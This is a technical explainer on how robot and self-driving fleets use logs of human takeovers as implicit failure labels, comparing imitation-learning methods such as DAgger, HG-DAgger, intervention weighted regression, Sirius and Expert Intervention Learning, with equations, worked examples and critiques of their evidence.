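# Human takeovers as failure labels in robot fleet data

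## What a takeover is and how it enters a robot's training data

A takeover happens when a person takes control from a robot or vehicle that has been running on its own, as when a safety driver turns the steering wheel or a teleoperator, who works a robot arm from a distance through a handheld controller or headset, starts moving the arm. The machine's log records the moment, and companies that run many such machines (a fleet) can use these records to train the next version of the control software. They reason that a person who steps in has presumably seen something go wrong, so the behaviour just before was bad. Nobody has to watch the recording and grade it. A judgement that a training method infers from whether and when a person acted is called an implicit label.

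The practice developed because robots that learn only from human examples tend to make mistakes in situations those examples don't cover.

### Policies and behaviour cloning

This software is called a policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does next. Today it is usually a large neural network. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes training across 96 robots, writes it as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$. The network, with parameters $\theta$, takes an observation $o_t$ (camera images, joint measurements) and an instruction $g$ in plain language, and returns a distribution over $A_t$, a short sequence of upcoming actions. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of 30 actions for two-armed robots, at 30 actions a second, so each output covers about one second of motion. A driving policy has the same form. *Improving While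 Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes in seven camera views and laser scans and, ten times a second, plans the car's path for the next six seconds.

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person does the task many times, the log stores pairs of observation and action, and the network learns to predict the action from the observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the network's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. That assumption does not hold here, because a policy's own actions determine what it observes next.

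Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If errors stayed separate, one would expect about $T\epsilon$ of them. But the first error can put the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers (the gripper a little too far left, say), where the figure $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The first slip can come at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most about $\epsilon$ each time, and can spoil up to $T$ steps. That gives

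$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. For a policy that errs once in a thousand steps on a task of 100 steps, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 10. This growth of small errors into large ones goes by the name of compounding error. The bound is a worst case, though a tight one: tasks exist on which the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

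Modern policies train on far more data and still show a similar problem. Wang and colleagues trained a reference policy on 336.6 hours of demonstrations. On four tasks of three to five minutes each, including brewing tea and packing shoes into a box, it averaged 0.68 on a scale where 1 means it completed every sub-step cleanly. They attribute part of the gap between imitation and their own method on these tasks to compounding errors, although the score doesn't distinguish compounding errors from other weaknesses.

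### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects expert advice in the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns from those demonstrations.
2. That policy runs, and the log keeps the states it visits, including the bad ones.
3. For each of those states the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
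4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats.

After enough rounds, some policy in the sequence satisfies $J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over all the states gathered in $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. The size of $u$ therefore depends on how much a person can still rescue after the robot makes a mistake. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. When the mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the bound grows with $T^2$ and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

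Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using a human expert to label states in a kart-racing game and a planning program to label them in Super Mario Bros. A planning program can label any state on request, but a person working with a physical robot cannot, at least not in real time. Wang and colleagues' robots have two arms with seven joints each, so a labeller would have to specify fourteen joint positions thirty times a second for a motion that the arms are not making.

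A car has few controls, but the expert needs feedback to steer it well. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. In the plain form of DAgger, the expert's steering never reaches the wheels. A mixed form gives the expert control at random for a fraction of the time steps. The expert then feels something like a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, as pilots do when their corrections make an aircraft oscillate. When Kelly and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the policy held control for more of the time. They suspected that the human's labels had become worse, but the experiment did not isolate this cause. Training this way on a real car is also dangerous because a half-trained policy is driving.

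### Watch, take over, hand back

People can supervise, and Kelly and colleagues built their variant, human-gated DAgger, around this ability. The expert watches the policy run, takes sole control when they judge that it has entered an unsafe state, steers back to safety, and then returns control. In the researchers' test car, the expert took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

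The same exchange works for robot arms. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the operator nudges the arms from their current position with a virtual-reality controller, then hands back control without restarting the task. The software clears the queue of planned actions at every handover because the robot might otherwise carry out a plan it made before the person moved it.

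The operator now works under natural conditions with real feedback, which improves the corrective actions. But the dataset contains corrections only where the operator decided to act, whereas DAgger required a label for every state the policy visited. What gets recorded therefore depends on the operator's eyesight, patience and reaction time. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

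### What the log holds

A reasonably complete takeover log would have these fields:

- The control-source flag records, for every frame or control step, whether the human or the policy was in control. Gu and colleagues store it beside each executed action and warn that it is not "a reward, correctness label, or quality score".
- Timestamps give the moment at which control changed hands. The robot's error began at some earlier time, which no sensor marks.
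- The policy version matters because a fleet keeps changing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes that robots on the same task may run different versions, and Wang and colleagues sent out new weights every 50 training steps. *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system from the robot maker AgiBot, has each robot switch versions at a safe point such as the gap between episodes, so that no recorded attempt mixes two policies.
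- Operator identity makes it possible to tell a cautious supervisor from a relaxed one.
- The reason for the takeover has to come from the operator. Tesla made a short menu of reasons compulsory for drivers in spring 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*.
- The outcome is usually success or failure for the whole attempt. In the system of Wang and colleagues an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success, and the same rule covers attempts in which a person helped. A rescued attempt can therefore count as a success of the pair, human and policy together.

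Real records tend to contain less information. *RoboLineage* (2026), a proposal for tracking robot data from one policy version to the next, defines a minimal record with identifiers for the robot, session and task, a time interval, operator events and a stop reason. The parent policy's identifier is optional. The record has no field for who the operator was or whether anyone was watching while the policy ran without intervention.

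Whole attempts can also be missing from the data. Gu and colleagues keep only the attempts that the operator confirms as successful, and discard those that failed, timed out or ended in a stop or an early reset. This makes sense if the aim is to collect good actions to copy, but anyone who later counts takeovers in such a dataset will miss those from the discarded attempts.

### Events that look alike

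Several different things can end a stretch of autonomous operation, and a bare flag or an end-of-run entry does little to tell them apart.

In the standard case, the operator initiates the takeover. They watch the robot and intervene when they judge that the attempt needs correcting, as with the robots of Wang and colleagues.

In a robot-requested takeover, software first flags a possible failure. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the network's internal representation of the current attempt with those of the expert demonstrations, and calls an idle operator when the distance passes a threshold. The paper reports an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent across four tasks. The system still raises false alarms and misses some failures, and it adjusts the threshold after each. A takeover of this kind therefore shows directly that the detector raised an alarm, and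 only indirectly that the policy was failing. After an alarm, the robot can retrace its motion to a point before the trouble while the operator rearranges the scene, so the human correction starts from an earlier and better state than the one that set off the alarm.

An emergency stop is a strong sign that somebody feared damage, but it includes no corrective action, so the data doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. A reset puts the arm or the objects back in place. It may follow a failure (Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a cup of marbles), or it may be routine, since robots also reset between attempts.

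In vehicles, the broad term is disengagement, which means the end of autonomous mode, whether the driver or the system caused it. System-initiated disengagements can have nothing to do with the quality of the driving. Some happen because the driver is inattentive. According to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a body of safety evidence in support of European approval, when a driver of its supervised self-driving system stops paying attention for long enough, the car shows a "Take Over Immediately" warning and slows to a halt if the driver doesn't respond. Other disengagements result from hardware or software faults. In a release note reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, Tesla promises better recovery from "temporary system degradations" and so fewer unnecessary disengagements. A training method that treats all of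 these disengagements as bad driving will teach the policy to avoid situations in which it drove well.

### Why fleets want these labels anyway

Robot fleets are attractive because they produce a lot of data. Wang and colleagues ran 16 robots on eight tasks for four hours per experiment, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data, including human corrections. In a longer run, the median attempt was available for training 41 seconds after it ended. Collecting their original demonstrations had taken 336.6 hours of human work. The updated policy reached an average score of 0.95 across all eight tasks. That score can't be attributed to takeovers alone, because the method also learns from the success or failure of every attempt, and it stores human corrections as ordinary data without marking what came before them as bad. *SOP* reports that the time needed to reach a given level of performance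 fell roughly in proportion to the size of the fleet.

Takeover labels need no annotator, but as Yu and colleagues observe, most systems that collect them need someone to watch full-time, which ties one person to one robot.

Cars already have a driver who can take over. Ren and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University and the Chinese carmaker Changan, use production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that automatically save the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. After filtering out broken recordings, they had 11,162 segments and just over four million frames, or roughly 186 hours if each segment runs its full minute. Training the policy simply to imitate these recordings raised its success rate from 70.87 to 75.30 per cent in test scenes reconstructed from real drives. The potential supply is far larger, since Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles under its supervised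 system in 2025 alone. In a release note reproduced by Tesla Oracle, Tesla asks drivers to pick a reason after taking over, to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving", but does not explain how the answers help. Electrek infers that they feed training directly.

### Two assumptions

Using a takeover log to label behaviour as good or bad requires assuming that the policy was failing whenever a human took over and doing acceptably whenever no one did.

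Ren and colleagues start from a rule that relies on both assumptions. Every frame in the 6 seconds before a takeover counts as a negative example, while ordinary autonomous driving and the human driving after the takeover count as examples to imitate. The rule treats all takeovers alike, although their causes in the logs include navigation problems (35.8 per cent) and obstacle avoidance (22.3 per cent). Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is shaky because drivers may intervene too late or unnecessarily, and much of their method is meant to limit the effect of these errors.

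The second assumption is easier to overlook because it concerns the much larger part of the data, in which nobody took over. It holds only if somebody was watching, would have noticed an error and would have thought it worth acting on. The number of takeovers can fall because the policy has improved or because operators help less than they should. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that fewer interventions may lower costs while withholding help that the robot needed. Gu and colleagues saw their operators take over less as training went on. They interpret that decline only as less work for the operator, and they measured the policy in separate trials, 20 per task, in which nobody was allowed to help.

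## Weighting training examples by who was in control

The simplest use of a takeover log keeps behaviour cloning and changes only how much each recorded frame counts. In ordinary behaviour cloning every pair of observation and action has the same influence on the network. A weighted version multiplies each pair's contribution by a number $w$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

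Here $D$ is the dataset, $s$ is a recorded state and $a$ is the action that followed it. A frame with weight 2 counts as much as two copies of that frame, and a frame with weight 0 is ignored. The control-source flag is enough to set basic weights, so nobody has to define a reward or train a second network to judge the actions.

A made-up recording shows how the methods differ. A robot's attempt lasts 60 seconds, and the log stores 10 frames a second, for a total of 600. At 36 seconds the policy starts to go wrong, for example by lowering the gripper beside the object. The operator takes over at 40 seconds, fixes the problem and hands back control at 48 seconds, and the policy then finishes the task. The log holds 80 human frames and 520 policy frames. The 40 policy frames that show the error carry the same flag as the 480 acceptable ones.

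### Keeping only the human frames

Human-gated DAgger gives every human frame a weight of 1 and every policy frame a weight of 0. Kelly and colleagues write the operator's decision as a gating function. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the permitted set, meaning all the states that the operator considers safe. The function $g(x_t)$ equals 1 when the current state $x_t$ lies outside $\mathcal{P}$ and 0 when it lies inside, and the action that reaches the vehicle is

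$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human and $\pi_{N_i}$ the policy in training round $i$. The round adds these pairs to the dataset:

$$D_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t) = 1\}$$

The human acts on the full state $x_t$, while the policy receives only an observation $o_t$. In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, that observation was a few numbers, such as speed, heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. If a driver brakes for something those numbers don't capture, the network learns from the resulting pair to brake when its observation contains no reason to.

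The permitted set exists only in the operator's judgement, and each takeover reveals a point on its edge. Kelly and colleagues tried to recover that edge from the log. Their policy was an ensemble of networks trained for the same job, and they measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it. So the timing of takeovers held usable information about risk, although the method discards the policy's actions.

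Kelly and colleagues also tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. Behaviour cloning produced one collision and six road departures, DAgger one of each, and human-gated DAgger none. The test covered five obstacle layouts, and they treat the result as a hint that the method deserves more testing.

Human-gated DAgger keeps 80 frames from the 60-second recording. It discards all 40 error frames, which is desirable, but it also discards the 480 frames in which the policy worked correctly.

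### Bringing the policy's frames back

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that this loss is harmful. A network retrained without its own recent behaviour can change considerably between rounds and then make new mistakes in states where nobody has corrected it. Training on policy frames keeps the network close to its previous behaviour, so it returns to the states where the corrections apply.

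In robot manipulation, a bottleneck is a state where only a precise sequence of movements works. When a robot inserts a pod into a coffee machine, for example, a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim. "Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning Using Remote Teleoperation" argues that operators tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through. If so, the takeover marks where the difficulty is, and the frames recorded under human control show how to get past it.

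They supported this with a derivation that treats human and policy as taking turns at one optimisation problem. The human, by choosing when to take over, shapes a distribution $q$ of recorded attempts $\tau$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[\log R(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)\big]$$

$R(\tau)$ is the return, the total reward that an attempt earns. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the data have moved from what the current policy would produce alone. The policy then takes its turn by behaviour cloning on $q$, and the cycle repeats. Human-gated DAgger amounts to assuming that $q$ contains human frames only, which moves it a long way from the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues assumed a mixture:

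$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a), \qquad \alpha = \frac{|D_R|}{|D_I|}$$

Here $\rho_I$ and $\rho_R$ are the empirical distributions of the human and policy frames, and $|D_I|$ and $|D_R|$ are the sizes of the two sets. This choice of $\alpha$ gives each source half of the training weight, which the program implements by drawing half of every batch from each set. The derivation gives a reason to include both sources but doesn't determine $\alpha$. Mandlekar and colleagues chose equal halves because that worked across their datasets without tuning. They named the method intervention weighted regression.

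For the tests, operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and steered it with a smartphone. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to load and close a coffee machine. Every method started from 30 demonstrations and went through three rounds of takeovers. Each round ended when the operator had supplied about a third as many human frames as the original demonstrations contained, so the methods received equal amounts of human work. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

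| Training data and rule | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Both sources, no balancing | 74.7 | not tested |
| Intervention weighted regression | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On threading, adding the policy frames at their natural frequency gained nothing over discarding them. The improvement came only with the balancing.

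A better policy also produces better data in the next round, so part of the advantage might have come from that data. To check this, Mandlekar and colleagues retrained each method on the final datasets that the other methods had collected. On the data from human-gated DAgger, intervention weighted regression still reached 87.3 per cent on threading and 85.6 per cent on the coffee machine. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the weighting.

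The size of the effect is less certain. Each figure averages the scores of the best checkpoints from three training runs, which inflates the results for every method, and the reported spread is often 5 to 10 points. The policies were also small recurrent networks that received the exact positions of the objects, so these numbers don't carry over directly to today's large camera-based policies.

In the 60-second recording, $\alpha$ is 520/80, so each human frame gets 6.5 times the weight of a policy frame. The network still imitates the 40 error frames because they are among the policy frames, which carry half the total weight.

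How much harm the error frames do depends on whether human examples cover the same states. If the network could not tell the error frames from the correction frames, the best fit under the weighted loss would give each action a probability equal to its share of the weight in that state. The probability of the erroneous action would then fall from 33 per cent without weighting to about 7 per cent with it. But the operator took over at 40 seconds, after the gripper had already gone wrong, so the recording contains no corrective action for the states between 36 and 40 seconds. Unless an earlier demonstration passes through those states, the mistake is the only example, and a flexible network can fit a lone example however small its weight.

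### Removing the seconds before the takeover

The obvious repair is to give the frames just before a takeover a weight of zero. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built this into a system called Sirius. It sorts all frames into four classes and gives each a target share $P^*(c)$ of the training weight:

- Human frames from takeovers get one half.
- Frames in the pre-takeover window get nothing.
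- Frames from the original demonstrations keep the share that they have in the dataset.
- All other policy frames get whatever remains.

The weight of a single frame is $w = P^*(c)/P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the class's actual share of the data. Intervention weighted regression puts the demonstrations in the same class as the policy frames, so the demonstrations lose influence as the policy's recordings pile up. Keeping the demonstrations as a separate class corrects this. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues note in the 2024 journal version that removing the policy frames altogether would turn Sirius back into human-gated DAgger.

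The pre-takeover window covers 15 robot actions, or about two seconds, a length Liu and colleagues based on their operator's average reaction time. In the 60-second recording, a two-second window begins at 38 seconds and removes 20 of the 40 error frames. The other 20 stay in the data as ordinary policy behaviour because this operator needed four seconds to act. With this window, each human frame has a weight of 3.75 and each remaining policy frame has a weight of 0.6. A longer window would remove the other 20 error frames here, but it would also remove good behaviour from recordings where the operator reacted faster, so the right length depends on how long the operator takes to act.

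Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and on two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the real arm than the best earlier methods, which included intervention weighted regression. The real-arm figure is less well supported, because they trained each method only once, tried out five checkpoints briefly and ran 32 trials with the one that looked best.

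They also tested the parts of the scheme separately, using data from the first round of takeovers in simulation. Performance fell when they treated any one of the special classes as ordinary policy frames. This included the pre-takeover class, so imitating the seconds before a takeover measurably hurt performance in these tasks. They then tested shares of human frames ranging from the natural level to the point where no ordinary policy frames remained, and performance peaked at one half. They argue that a smaller share underuses the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data.

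Liu and colleagues also compared Sirius with a reinforcement-learning method that turned the same classes into rewards, with a small bonus for human frames and a small penalty for pre-takeover frames. The reinforcement-learning method did worse. They attribute this partly to the data, in which every attempt succeeded because the operator rescued the failing ones. A method that has to learn which situations lead to failure then has no failed attempts to compare with the successful ones.

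Takeovers can also be used to decide which whole attempts to store. In the simulated nut-assembly task, the robot had accumulated more than 3,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues capped the storage at 500 and tried five rules for what to delete. Deleting the attempts with the fewest takeovers first was the only rule that matched the performance of keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Long stretches of undisturbed operation seem to have added little here once the network had trained on enough of them.

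All of these experiments relied on one operator. For the journal version, Liu and colleagues recruited 12 people and pooled their data. Sirius still outperformed intervention weighted regression and unweighted cloning, but this test used only one simulated task and one round of takeovers.

### What newer systems keep and discard

The half share for human data has since become a common default. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, use it to train a robot arm with a many-fingered hand. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes an update that draws half of each batch from takeovers and half from the data used for ordinary supervised training. The evidence for exactly one half is modest, mainly the sweep by Liu and colleagues on two simulated tasks. A fixed share makes each human frame count for more as takeovers become rarer, so a clumsy correction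 late in training can have a large effect.

DexHiL deals with the policy's mistakes differently from Sirius. If an attempt contains takeovers, Han and colleagues keep only the part from the start of the last takeover to the completion of the task. They argue that attempts with several takeovers contain incoherent actions, and that training on these can make the policy oscillate between conflicting behaviours. In the 60-second recording, this rule keeps 200 frames, made up of the 80 human frames and the 120 that the policy produced afterwards. It needs no estimate of the operator's reaction time, but it discards 360 acceptable frames along with the 40 bad ones. If the operator had taken over again at 55 seconds, the rule would keep only the last 50 frames and discard the first correction too.

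The rules treat the same recording as follows, if one looks at this recording alone:

| Rule | Human frames used | Policy frames used | Error frames among them | Error frames' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames equal | 80 | 520 | 40 | 6.7% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 80 | 520 | 40 | 3.8% |
| Sirius, two-second window | 80 | 500 | 20 | 2.0% |
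| DexHiL | 80 | 120 | 0 | 0% |

After three rounds, DexHiL pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a plush toy in 13 of 20. Policies trained on the same number of attempts, all ordinary demonstrations, succeeded 15 and 7 times. Policies trained online with takeovers but without the weighting succeeded 16 and 4 times, slightly worse than plain demonstrations on the toy task. These results support the weighting more than the filter, because Han and colleagues report no run that changes only the filter.

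*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* uses a similar split to assign outcome labels. When an attempt includes a takeover, only the policy's frames after the takeover receive the final success or failure label. The policy's earlier frames are stored without an outcome label, so that the behaviour that made the takeover necessary isn't counted as successful when the attempt is rescued.

Modern policies also make the flag harder to assign because they predict actions in sequences (chunks), and a chunk can begin under the policy's control and end under the human's. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* counts a stretch of 50 steps as human if the operator controlled at least 10 of them. TIDE, a system by Gu and colleagues, drops any chunk whose 50 steps don't all have the same source.

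As a result, a correction shorter than 50 steps, about 1.7 seconds at 30 steps a second, yields no human chunk. Training also excludes every chunk that begins in the last 49 steps before a takeover, even though the method adds no pre-takeover window. But if an error lasts four seconds (120 steps) before the takeover, 71 chunks still begin inside it and count as ordinary policy behaviour.

TIDE can keep those chunks in training because each one carries a label for its source. Gu and colleagues use two learned labels, one for human chunks and one for policy chunks, and train the network to predict actions given the label. The original demonstrations count as human. When the robot works on its own, the software always supplies the human label, so that the network predicts the kind of action a person would have taken. The policy's chunks can still help the network learn about situations that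 the human chunks don't cover. The two modes share one set of parameters, so how cleanly they separate has to be tested.

Balancing is necessary here too. In the task of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the operator controlled only 3.69 per cent of 38,839 frames. Based on frame counts, sampling both sources equally therefore repeats human material roughly 26 times as often as policy material.

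On that task TIDE reached 80.0 per cent of the possible progress in 20 trials without help, or 32 of 40 milestones at two per trial. The score fell to 65.0 per cent (26 milestones) without the source labels and to 67.5 per cent (27 milestones) when Gu and colleagues kept the labels but used only human chunks from the takeover sessions. The differences are small, and Gu and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that, as in the threading experiment, policy data didn't help until the training method distinguished it from human data.

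The robotics company Physical Intelligence also conditions its policy on a label, but this label rates the quality of actions. Its method RECAP, described in *π∗0.6* (2025), trains the policy alongside a value function, a network that estimates how well an attempt is likely to go from a given point. RECAP uses the value function to estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much better that action is than what the policy would normally do. The policy receives this estimate as one of two values, good or not good. RECAP treats human corrections as good actions.

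Every method above makes some version of this strong assumption, since none gives a human frame a lower weight for hesitation or poor aim. Operators are more selective than that. In the data for *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from human takeovers, operators discarded 71 successful attempts and redid them from the same frame, using their own judgment rather than a criterion fixed in advance.

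Some recent work uses more than the flag. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) weights each training sample using a graph built from the recorded states, and its data include the outcome of each attempt as well as the takeover times. *HELP* (2026) describes a tool that cuts the policy's own recordings into four kinds of segment. The tool keeps segments that make progress or recover from a mistake, and drops those that idle or lead to failure. It can therefore remove errors that no operator interrupted, if it recognises them.

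None of these weighting schemes can use the information in the dropped segments. An action with zero weight has no effect on training, so the policy may still choose it if similar examples elsewhere favour it. *HELP* reports an attempt to use the failure segments as negative examples, but found no sufficiently reliable way to do so under its training objective. Methods such as Expert Intervention Learning change the objective instead, so that a takeover counts against the behaviour that led to it.

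## Treating takeovers as penalties, constraints and negative preferences

Expert Intervention Learning uses the moments before a takeover as evidence against what the policy was doing. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presented the method and motivated it with the example of a rally driver supervising a self-driving car. The driver leaves the car alone while it stays on the track and takes the wheel when it starts to skid off. Copying the driver's recovery teaches the policy how to get back from the edge. The timing of the takeover also indicates that the middle of the track is better than the edge. The weighting schemes either ignore this information or use it only to delete frames.

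### Three sets of frames and three constraints

The method learns a cost function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. High scores are bad, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. The timing of each takeover sorts the recorded pairs of state and action into three sets:

- The good-enough set $\mathcal{G}$ holds the policy's frames up to some point before the takeover.
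- The bad set $\bar{\mathcal{G}}$ holds the last fraction $\alpha_L$ of the policy's frames. It can also include the first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the human's frames, because the car may still be in a bad position just after the driver grabs the wheel.
- The correction set $\mathcal{I}$ holds every human frame.

A frame of human driving can be in both the bad set and the correction set, because hard braking may be the best action available in a state the car should never have reached.

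In the 60-second recording from the previous section, the policy ran for 400 frames before the takeover. Setting $\alpha_L$ to 0.05 puts the last 20 of these in the bad set. The other 380 count as good enough, including the first 20 frames of the error.

Each set places a constraint on the cost function:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{for } (s,a)\in\mathcal{G}\\
Q_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{for } (s,a)\in\bar{\mathcal{G}}\\
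Q_\theta(s,a) &< Q_\theta(s,a') \text{ for every other action } a' && \text{for } (s,a)\in\mathcal{I}
\end{aligned}
$$

The threshold $B$ only separates good from bad, so its value is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. Counting violated constraints would give an objective that changes in jumps, which is hard to minimise. They replace the count with hinge losses, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation:

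$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{good}} &= \max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a)-B)\\
\ell_{\text{bad}} &= \max(0,\; B-Q_\theta(s,a))\\
\ell_{\text{human}} &= \textstyle\sum_{a'}\max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a'))
\end{aligned}
$$

A frame that scores −0.3 adds no loss if it is in the good-enough set. If it is in the bad set, it adds a loss of 0.3, and training pushes its cost up. The total loss is the sum of the first two losses plus $\lambda$ times the third, with $\lambda=1$ in the experiments. The formulas require no margin, so a function that equals $B$ everywhere also has zero loss. An implementation has to rule out that solution, for example by requiring good and bad frames to clear the threshold by a fixed amount.

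An uncorrected frame therefore means that the robot's action was "good enough". Its cost must be at most $B$, but it need not be the best action in that state, so the policy can choose a different one. The human's actions must rank above all others. In comments published by the conference, a reviewer of the paper by Spencer and colleagues objected that these rankings contradict each other if the driver passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next.

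### What the guarantee assumes about the operator

After every round, the method retrains on all the data gathered so far, as DAgger does, and it has a similar guarantee. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss over $N$ rounds of the best single set of parameters, chosen in hindsight. Let $\gamma_N$ be the average regret, meaning the learner's extra loss compared with that best choice. Then at least one policy in the sequence has an expected loss of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ in the states it visits itself. For strongly convex losses, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. The proof requires the cost function to be convex in its parameters, which is true of a weighted sum of fixed features but not of a neural network.

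This guarantee is about fitting the labels. The labels match what the operator wants only if the operator has a fixed region of acceptable behaviour, never interferes while the robot is inside it, and takes over "as soon as" the robot leaves it. One reviewer wrote that these conditions would probably fail with real people, who are inconsistent and whose standards shift as the robot improves. If the operator takes over late, the theorem still holds, but the labels count part of the error as good enough. An inconsistent operator also raises $\epsilon_N$, because no single cost function can satisfy contradictory labels.

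### Good at recovering, poor at staying out of trouble

Spencer and colleagues use the same theorem to explain a weakness of learning from corrections alone. Human-gated DAgger minimises only $\ell_{\text{human}}$, and measures it only in states the operator encounters after taking over. The guarantee therefore covers how well the policy imitates recoveries, but doesn't limit how often it gets into situations that need one. A car trained this way may have no data from the middle of the lane, so it can drift towards a wall, recover, and drift again. The other two losses cover the states before the takeover. By the same argument, they can work even without $\ell_{\text{human}}$, so a log of emergency stops with no corrections could in principle teach a robot to avoid situations that need intervention.

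To test this, they trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn in a corridor. The car located itself with a laser scanner and chose among 64 preset manoeuvres. The cost function was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the curvature of the path. The car planned 15 steps (about 3 metres) ahead, usually a much longer time than the operator needed to react, so they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They measured jerkiness by adding up how fast the steering angle changed.

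| Method | Human frames until collision-free | All frames until collision-free | Jerkiness after 24 rounds | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

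Human-gated DAgger needed half as much driving as Expert Intervention Learning to stop colliding, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. But its final policy weaved, as the argument predicts, while Expert Intervention Learning drove almost as smoothly as the human. Behaviour cloning was the smoothest of all but never learned to avoid the wall, so a low jerkiness score alone is weak evidence that a policy drives well.

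One reviewer suggested a different explanation. The operator judged the car on smoothness as well as collisions, but the corrections were abrupt swerves away from walls. Expert Intervention Learning could pick up the preference for smooth driving from the uncorrected frames, whereas human-gated DAgger received no examples of it. It fits the results equally well, and in practice the two explanations overlap. The experiment covered one corner, and the results include no measure of spread.

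In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning even needed fewer human frames than human-gated DAgger. Removing the first two losses from Expert Intervention Learning turns it into human-gated DAgger, so the comparison isolates what those losses contribute. But the simulated operator matched the method's assumptions exactly, which no human operator does. It was a program that scored actions with the same kind of cost function as the learner and took over the moment a score crossed a threshold.

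### The takeover as a negative reward

Spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating the driver would teach the policy to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. The paper's method, Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, therefore relies on when the human chooses to act, without assuming that the human's actions are good.

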